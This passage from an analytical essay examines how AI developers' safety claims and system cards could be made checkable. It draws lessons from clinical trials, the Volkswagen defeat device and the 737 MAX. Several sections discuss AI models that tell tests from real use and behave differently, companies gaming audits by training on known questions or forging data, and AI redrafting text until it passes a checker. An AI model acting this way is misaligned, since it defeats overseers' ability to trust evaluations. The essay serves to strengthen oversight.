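| Volkswagen A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen B | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not part of the laboratory tests | At or below the limit, except for about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads |

On these figures, the first Volkswagen emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much nitrogen oxide per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. No reasonable difference in driving style explains a factor of 30. By contrast, when a developer reports a refusal rate of 94% and an outsider measures 90%, the two can argue for months about whether different prompts or marking rules explain the gap.

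The researchers had also addressed several innocent explanations. They had scanned the cars for faults and found none. The same kind of equipment gave low readings for the BMW on most routes, which made a measurement error less likely. Cold engines pollute more, and only the laboratory test included a cold start, so the laboratory figure should have been higher than the road figure.

This still didn't prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The legal limit applied only to the official test, and both Volkswagens had passed that test. Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about the three cars. They suggested that one Volkswagen polluted more while cleaning its soot filter because the cleaning interfered with the device that traps nitrogen oxides. The other Volkswagen even stayed below the limit on flat highway with the cruise control on.

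According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the cars' software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect when the car was being tested. A car on rollers follows a known pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road.

Passing the official test was therefore misleading evidence about these cars. Every laboratory that repeated the test correctly would have got the same low emissions reading, and each new pass would have made the false conclusion look better supported. Publishing the protocol had also helped Volkswagen's engineers, because they knew exactly what the software had to recognise. The researchers found the fault by setting the protocol aside and measuring emissions in real driving, which the test was supposed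 to represent.

The university reported its measurements in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and announced a voluntary recall that December, but California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen's engineers admitted on 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the report, that they had used a "defeat device". By then the regulators, who alone could stop Volkswagen from selling cars, were refusing to approve its 2016 diesels until it explained the results.

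### An out-of-date limit on the 737 MAX

Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX included an exact figure of the kind most environmental statements lack. A new automatic system, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail. Dominic Gates of the *Seattle Times* reported in *Flawed analysis, failed oversight* (2019) that the analysis Boeing gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed the limit of this tilt as 0.6 degrees. The tail can tilt a little less than 5 degrees in that direction.

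Boeing's conclusion depended on this number. Boeing judged that if MCAS wrongly activated in normal flight and moved the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, it might distress people on board but wouldn't kill them. The link between a technical figure and a safety claim is much clearer here than in most system cards.

During flight tests, Boeing's engineers found that MCAS needed more power to work at low speeds, and they raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The analysis Gates described still listed the limit as 0.6 degrees. It also didn't account for MCAS activating again each time the pilots corrected it, which could make the total movement much larger than either figure. MCAS relied on a single sensor and had no backup if that sensor failed.

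That happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. After the first, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that gave the limit as 2.5 degrees. According to Gates, FAA engineers who had seen the figure of 0.6 had not known about the higher limit.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff had known about the change, but that key certification engineers said they hadn't. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The people who could have compared the two numbers therefore worked in different offices, and some of them worked for Boeing.

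Pilots, airlines and the public had even less information. The safety analysis was confidential, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Publishing the analysis might have helped, because an engineer elsewhere could have asked why one sensor was enough. But a reader would also have needed the finished aircraft's specification to see that the limit was wrong. Without it, they would probably have believed the 0.6 figure, as some of the regulator's own engineers did.

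The figure was accurate when Boeing first wrote it. AI developers have a similar problem when a document depends on an earlier one. For example, a reader can rely on the GPT-5.1 addendum only if OpenAI checked that the GPT-5 card's account of the safeguards was still true of the new model.

### Who could check, and who had a reason to?

The table compares the four cases. They are more useful for seeing what checking a filing required than for estimating how often filings fail. They are a poor sample for that estimate because they include Volkswagen and Boeing, which are famous for having gone wrong.

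| Case | How specific were the claims? | What could outsiders get? | Who had a reason to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 13% of sampled outcomes fully specified | Registry entries, and protocols for 43% of the COMPare trials | Academics interested in research standards |
| Environmental statements | 24% of forecasts had a number | The finished project, but often no measurements | Almost nobody, once an agency had approved the project |
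| Volkswagen | An exact legal limit | The cars, the test and portable equipment | A non-profit interested in European rules, then regulators |
| 737 MAX | An exact limit on one movement | Almost nothing before the first crash | The regulator, which had delegated much of the work |

Specificity alone doesn't explain the results, since Boeing's figure was about as exact as the limit on nitrogen oxides. The difference was that a university could test a Volkswagen on the road but couldn't have bought a 737 MAX and tried out a sensor failure. Even access wasn't always enough. Anyone could have counted the tankers in the harbour near Boston, but it took a research grant and several years for someone to do it.

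Unlike fund managers, nobody in these four cases could profit from finding a false statement. The ICCT paid for the car tests because of a policy argument on another continent, and if it had been satisfied with the official results, the cheating might have lasted years longer. Anyone writing a rule that relies on outsiders to check documents also has to consider who will pay them, since there are few interested volunteers.

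The cases also differ in what happened after someone found a problem. California's regulator could keep Volkswagen's new diesels off the market, and Volkswagen confessed, but the COMPare team could only write letters. In AI, the European Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market, while an academic who finds an error in a system card has about as much power over the developer as COMPare had over *NEJM*.

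### How far do AI models differ from drugs, cars and aircraft?

In one respect, AI models are easier to check than any of these. An outsider with the right model and the test questions can often rerun a test in hours, while repeating a drug trial takes years and needs patients, and nobody can repeat the building of a dam. Researchers can also save a copy of a model and test exactly the same one again, which they can't do with a patient or a river.

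This advantage depends on the developer. Volkswagen couldn't take back the cars it had sold, or prevent a university from driving one. Most leading AI models run on the developer's computers, and customers send them requests over the internet. The developer can change the model or its filters, refuse certain requests, or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Models that anyone can download are much more like cars, because an outsider can keep a copy and remove the safeguards.

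The law also set a limit on nitrogen oxides that applied to every manufacturer. There is no legal limit on how much an AI model may help someone make a biological weapon, and scientists don't have a unit for measuring that help. An outsider can show that a company has exceeded a limit it set for itself, but it's harder to show that the limit was set at the wrong level.

The Volkswagen case is the closest parallel to the worry that AI models recognise tests and behave differently in them. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to do this, and investigators could eventually find it. A model might learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, and there would be no separate code to find. Testing a model in realistic conditions is the equivalent of driving the car on the road. That works for problems such as flattery or poor medical advice, which outsiders can observe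 in ordinary conversations. It works less well for weapons, because nobody can responsibly let a model help with a real attack to see how much difference it makes.

Claims about the overall risk from a model are more like environmental forecasts. Whether a model causes serious harm depends partly on who uses it, what tools they connect it to and what defences other people have built, just as the traffic in the harbour depended on a power station, so a developer can describe its model perfectly and still be wrong about the result. A developer's promises about its own conduct, such as monitoring every internal use or keeping a safeguard switched on, should be easier to check if it also agrees to keep records and show them to someone.

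Aircraft differ from AI models in a more basic way. Boeing's engineers chose the limit on MCAS and wrote it into the software, so they could have copied the correct figure into the safety analysis. An AI developer has no such figure for what its model can do, because the model's abilities come from training and nobody specifies them in advance. The nearest thing is a test score, and testers who try harder may get a higher one. To avoid Boeing's mistake, an AI developer would have to rerun the important tests after each significant change to the model.

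## Can a demand for checkable detail do harm?

A demand for checkable detail can do harm, mostly because of how the rules are written. A company can prove a narrow statement that leaves a false impression, or spend its effort on whatever is easiest to measure. Better rules could reduce both problems. Detail itself can also do harm, because some test material is dangerous to publish and every extra page takes up readers' time.

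### Proofs that mislead

Researchers have developed cryptographic methods that let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don’t Trust the Process*, argue that such methods can undermine accountability. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI companies are in a race, so they are tempted to overstate how well their systems work and how responsibly they behave.
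2. Outsiders can't easily catch them, because companies restrict access to protect trade secrets, privacy and security.
3. Researchers have responded with cryptographic and statistical ways of verifying specific claims under those restrictions.
4. To build one, they have to turn a messy question about governance into something a computer can calculate. This takes assumptions that the field shares but hasn't examined.
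5. Some of these assumptions are fallacies, which leave loopholes for dishonest companies.
6. People therefore trust the process more than they should.

Suppose the maker of Model M published a cryptographic proof that the version on sale refused 94% of 2,000 harmful prompts. The proof could be valid even if the company had picked easy prompts, counted partial answers as refusals or trained M on the same prompts. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a paper on checking AI-produced research, distinguishes between an author's claim, what a tool runs and the tool's verdict. A good tool gives a reliable verdict on what it ran, but it can't establish that what it ran matches the claim.

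Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed that the loopholes are real. In the schemes they attacked, the company can see the test data before it commits to a model. It can then forge its training data so that a model honestly trained on it does well on the test and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, a model passed with over 99% accuracy on the test data but scored under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Of nine published schemes, they found three open to this kind of attack. Three more would be open to it if auditors used public test data, as the papers proposing those schemes suggest.

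The last step of the argument is harder to establish. Without a proof, the company has all the same loopholes and can also invent the score, because readers have to take its word. A proof makes matters worse only if people read too much into it, or if a regulator accepts it in place of a better check. Some people who build these methods share this worry. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a way to prove that a particular safety filter ran when an AI agent produced an answer, and warns against advertising this as "proof-of-safety".

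None of the four vendors covered in *Beyond Training* (2026) offers cryptographic proofs of its models' outputs, because generating them for the largest models still costs far too much. But the objection applies to ordinary detail as well. Even the fourth version of the claim about Model M, with its falsification condition, has a loophole. The developer knows the 150 questions in Test T, so it could train M to fail them. A regulator who reran the test would get 31% again and learn nothing about how M does on other questions.

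Paris has since worked on a partial remedy. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) proposes that the company first finalize the model, the marking rules and a program that generates test questions. A public lottery draw then determines the questions, so the company can't train on them in advance and anyone can reconstruct the same set.

The company does most of the work. It has to run the model on about

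*m* = 8 ln(2*k*/δ) / *g*²

questions, where *k* is the number of claims and δ is the accepted chance of an unrepresentative draw. The gap *g* is the difference between an error small enough to accept and one large enough to reject. For one claim, with δ at 5% and *g* at 10 percentage points, the company needs about 2,950 questions. It could support ten claims with about 4,800. Halving *g* to 5 points would raise the number for one claim to about 11,800.

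The auditor checks far fewer answers. In one version, the company gives its total score and a total for each half of the questions. The auditor picks one half at random, asks for the totals of its two halves, and continues until only one question is left. The auditor then marks that question independently. If the company lied about the overall total, it must also lie about at least one half at each stage, so the auditor has a chance of reaching a false answer. The auditor repeats this enough times to make a successful lie unlikely. When *g* halves, the number of answers the auditor checks only about doubles, while the company's work quadruples.

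This answers the objection about known test questions, but it doesn't show that the questions resemble real use. Suppose the generated requests and real ones differ by at most two percentage points in how often any kind of request appears. M's overall refusal rate in real use could then differ from the test result by at most two points. But for a kind of request that makes up 10% of the test, the refusal rate could differ by up to 2 × 0.02 / (0.10 − 0.02), or 50 points. The overall rate can therefore be accurate even when the rate for a rare and dangerous kind of request is far off.

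I think Paris and colleagues are right about what a proof can hide, but this doesn't count against asking for proof. They don't reject verification, and they want researchers to develop both technical and non-technical methods. A regulator could accept the proof of M's refusal rate as evidence about those prompts and still ask who chose them.

### Effort goes where the numbers are

A company has a limited number of people to test a model before release. In a week, the maker of Model M might measure how often M refuses 2,000 prompts. Finding out whether M would help a novice through months of laboratory work takes a long trial with human participants, and the result may be ambiguous. If a rule rewards companies for the number of checkable statements they make, the maker has a reason to run ten more refusal tests instead of the trial.

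Companies may also fix only what an inspector measures. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes a provider that removed the scams regulators found in their searches but did not filter scams systematically. This let it avoid both a crackdown and the cost of verifying all its advertisements. The regulators' results were accurate for their own searches but gave a false impression of what other people's searches returned.

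Rare failures are especially hard to measure. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) studied calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Wang proved that, other things being equal, even the best method of estimating calibration error is imprecise by an amount proportional to the cube root of ε/*m*, where ε is the model's error rate and *m* is the number of test examples. If the error rate falls to a tenth of its previous value, an auditor therefore needs 100 times as many examples to get the same precision relative to that rate. This result is about calibration, but it suggests that companies could need far fewer test examples to make precise claims about common, minor failures than about rare, serious ones.

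The GPT-5 card is some evidence against a strong pull of this kind. OpenAI devoted 29 of the card's 74 claims to biological and chemical weapons, even though these are among the hardest dangers to measure. But it wrote the card before SB 53 took effect, so the card shows little about how companies respond to a rule that rewards checkable claims. DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is evidence for such a pull, since nine of its 11 tests of situational awareness measured almost the same ability.

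A rule can reduce the pull by requiring developers to report, along with the score, how far the test evidence is from the claim about real use. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe et al., 2026) recommends reporting templates that make this gap explicit. With such a template, the maker of M would have to write that it measured refusals in single conversations and has no evidence about months of help.

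### Publishing the questions

Publishing questions about making pathogens, or prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, would do harm even if everyone read them correctly. Companies cannot prevent this harm by writing their documents better.

Published questions can also leak into training data, with effects that depend on what the test measures. If M was trained on the answers to a biology test, it will score higher and look more dangerous than it is. That result errs toward caution, but it gives the company an excuse to dismiss a high score. If M has learned to refuse the exact prompts in a refusal test, it will look safer than it is, and members of the public who rerun the published prompts could be wrongly reassured.

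Luck and colleagues conclude that audits are unlikely to be secure if they use public test sets, or if they reuse a set after the company has learned much of it. Two of the four conditions for checking a claim therefore conflict. Publishing the questions gives outsiders access, but over time it weakens the link between the score and the conclusion about safety.

STREAM accepts redacted examples, which avoid most of the danger, but nobody can rerun a test from one redacted question. Rerunning it would require showing the rest to a confidential panel like the one Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed.

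Technology could replace some of the trust that confidential review requires. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes running safety tests inside a secure, isolated part of a computer. Outsiders can then verify that a specific test was run on a specific model and that nobody changed the results. They can't tell whether the questions were good, so a reviewer would still have to read them.

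Companies could also generate new questions for every audit. *AudiFair* does this for fairness tests. It keeps the model private and uses a cryptographic coin toss to prevent a dishonest company from manipulating the test data. This approach works well for ordinary subjects. For weapons, a program that could write good new questions might be as dangerous to publish as the questions themselves, and experts would still have to check the answers.

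The risk of misuse is a strong reason not to publish certain details, but a weak reason not to record them. A company can publish the number of prompts, the marking rules and its danger threshold, and share the pathogen questions privately with a reviewer.

### Long cards and AI authors

An average system card in Campsie and colleagues' collection takes more than two hours to read at 240 words a minute, and the whole collection with its supporting pages takes about 33 hours. Each added detail may be worthwhile but still make the important one harder to find. If companies can also be sued over what they leave out, they will add generic warnings, as they do in their reports to investors.

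Samadi argues that the future of system cards depends less on longer reports than on "a more disciplined public chain between evidence and claim". A rule could therefore require a company to put its main conclusions first, each with the results that support it and the result that would overturn it, and leave the rest for an appendix. Readers would still have to trust that nothing in the appendix contradicts those conclusions. That isn't always safe, as Simula's complaint about worrying results beneath a reassuring headline shows.

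A long document used to be at least weak evidence of care, because somebody had to spend weeks writing it. An AI model can write 100 fluent pages in minutes, including a description of a test's limitations, even if nobody at the company has thought about them. If companies use AI to write their cards, a detailed passage will no longer be much evidence that anyone did the work carefully.

The quality of these documents could fall before it rises. Staff won't rely on AI models to write them while the models are obviously bad at it, and relying on them will be reasonable once they are very good. The danger is in between, when the drafts are just good enough for a busy team to accept and the mistakes are hard to see. Companies would then be publishing worse documents while their models were becoming more dangerous.

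A detailed rubric might make this worse. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* explains that when researchers judge a mathematical translation only by whether the proof checker Lean accepts it, the AI keeps revising until it passes. This test rewards replacing the author's argument as much as translating it. A company could similarly have a model redraft its card until it scored full marks on every STREAM criterion. The card would then describe the tests completely, but the description could still be wrong.

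Using a second AI to check the first only partly solves the problem. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), the author used an AI checker on economic theory written with AI help and found it a "strong but unreliable mathematician". It raised false alarms that a person had to sort through. The author was more worried about missed errors, because the AI that helped write the theory and the AI that checked it could make the same mistake. Some numerical checks also used only one random starting point, which could hide a problem.

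But AI could also improve the underlying work. A company could use it to repeat experiments that staff had time to run only once, or to read every transcript instead of a sample. Outside critics could use it to search long cards for contradictions. For outsiders to benefit, they need the results and transcripts themselves. A rule that requires these, and a statement of who checked each main claim and how, would be harder to satisfy with fluent text than one that requires longer explanations.

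### When the model changes

A precise statement may describe a version of the model that nobody uses any more. *notes on claude 4 system card* quotes a passage in which Anthropic attributes some test findings largely to a fault in an early snapshot. That snapshot too readily followed harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model gets before a conversation. Anthropic reduced the problem after those tests, so the findings could be accurate and still be a poor guide to the model that customers got.

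The problem continues after release. Couteau and colleagues point out that their certificates apply only to a fixed model, question generator and marking rule, so a company that changes any of these needs a new certificate. If the maker of M updated it every two weeks and a full set of tests took three weeks, the complete results would never describe the current version.

A short test could catch the larger changes. *A Sketched Proposal for Interrogatory, Low-Friction Model Cards* suggests that each card include a log of changes and a small test that others can rerun. It also suggests an optional "living card" that updates automatically and shows the differences. Suppose the maker reran 200 refusal prompts after each update. If M's refusal rate fell from 94% to 85%, the drop would be about three standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. A fall to 90% would be only about 1.5 standard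 errors, so the test could easily miss it. These figures treat the two runs as independent. Comparing M's answers prompt by prompt would usually detect smaller changes.

Automatic updates need to preserve earlier claims, because otherwise a company could erase a statement that had turned out to be false. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every version of an entry, and model cards could do the same.

Checking during use is another option. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* criticises certificates based on a fixed dataset, because the data a service receives may change or its provider may cheat. It proposes checking fairness on the data the service receives while running. This suits a property that a computer can calculate from everyday use, but it would be much less helpful for finding out whether M could help make a weapon, since very few users try to use it for that.

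Outdated detail is still better than a statement so vague that it rules nothing out and therefore never goes out of date. Boeing's limit of 0.6 degrees was dangerous because engineers relied on it after it had changed, but the exact figure also made it possible to find the error. The remedy is to attach a version and a date to each claim, and to say which changes to the model require a new test.

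### Different readers need different details

A researcher may want to know how many attempts a model had at each question, but that number would be useless to most investors. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should decide who a report is for and what decision it should inform. One report can't satisfy every audience, because investors need to know about risks to a company's finances, governments about effects on society, and AI researchers about safety and security.

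Allison-Hope and Wallace borrow a test from financial reporting, which treats information as material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to change the main readers' decisions. They think benchmark scores are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers, and that high-level information about strategy, risks and responsibility is more likely to be material. Both have long experience of corporate reporting and focus on investors. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted recommendations for this kind of disclosure, and Allison-Hope consults for it.

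OpenAI's card for its child-safety classifier, a program that detects images of child sexual abuse, shows why high-level information isn't always enough. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, platforms had relied on very few such programs, whose makers revealed very little about how well the programs worked. OpenAI published detection rates by estimated age, race and sex, along with the trade-off between missing abuse images and raising false alarms.

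At a 61.3% detection rate, the main signal would miss about 387 of every 1,000 abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 97 to 155 for the other racial groups. An overall average could have hidden this gap. If a tenth of the images were tagged as Black and the classifier caught 87% of the rest, the average would be about 84%, close to the rate for the other groups.

Rodriguez and colleagues explain that these figures help people who run child-safety systems decide where to set the detection threshold and when to bring in human reviewers. A platform could lower its threshold to catch more abuse, for example, and accept that staff would look at more innocent images. The figures also give OpenAI and other developers a specific fault to investigate. Rodriguez and colleagues note that greater transparency has led to less racial bias in other areas of image recognition.

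These practitioners benefit from the figures even though most of them can't rerun OpenAI's test. Detail can therefore be useful to people who can't check it, as long as it is true. A platform that set its threshold using a false figure would miss children without knowing why, so somebody with lawful access to the images should still check the figures.

The two articles conflict less than they first appear to. Allison-Hope and Wallace accept that different readers need different documents, and the classifier's card has a clear audience with a decision to make. Their argument counts against writing a single document for everyone and against judging a card by how much it contains. A government official might need only one sentence from the card, saying that the classifier misses far more abuse of children tagged as Black, with a reference to the full results.

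Publishing such figures also puts the company that goes first at a disadvantage. Rodriguez and colleagues write that companies fear criticism or even liability if they disclose how their systems fail. Critics can now quote the 61.3% against OpenAI, but they have no such number for its competitors, whose programs may be better or worse. If companies face more hostility for disclosing failures than for staying silent, they will learn not to disclose them. A rule that required every maker of these classifiers to report the same figures would remove that disadvantage and let platforms compare the products.
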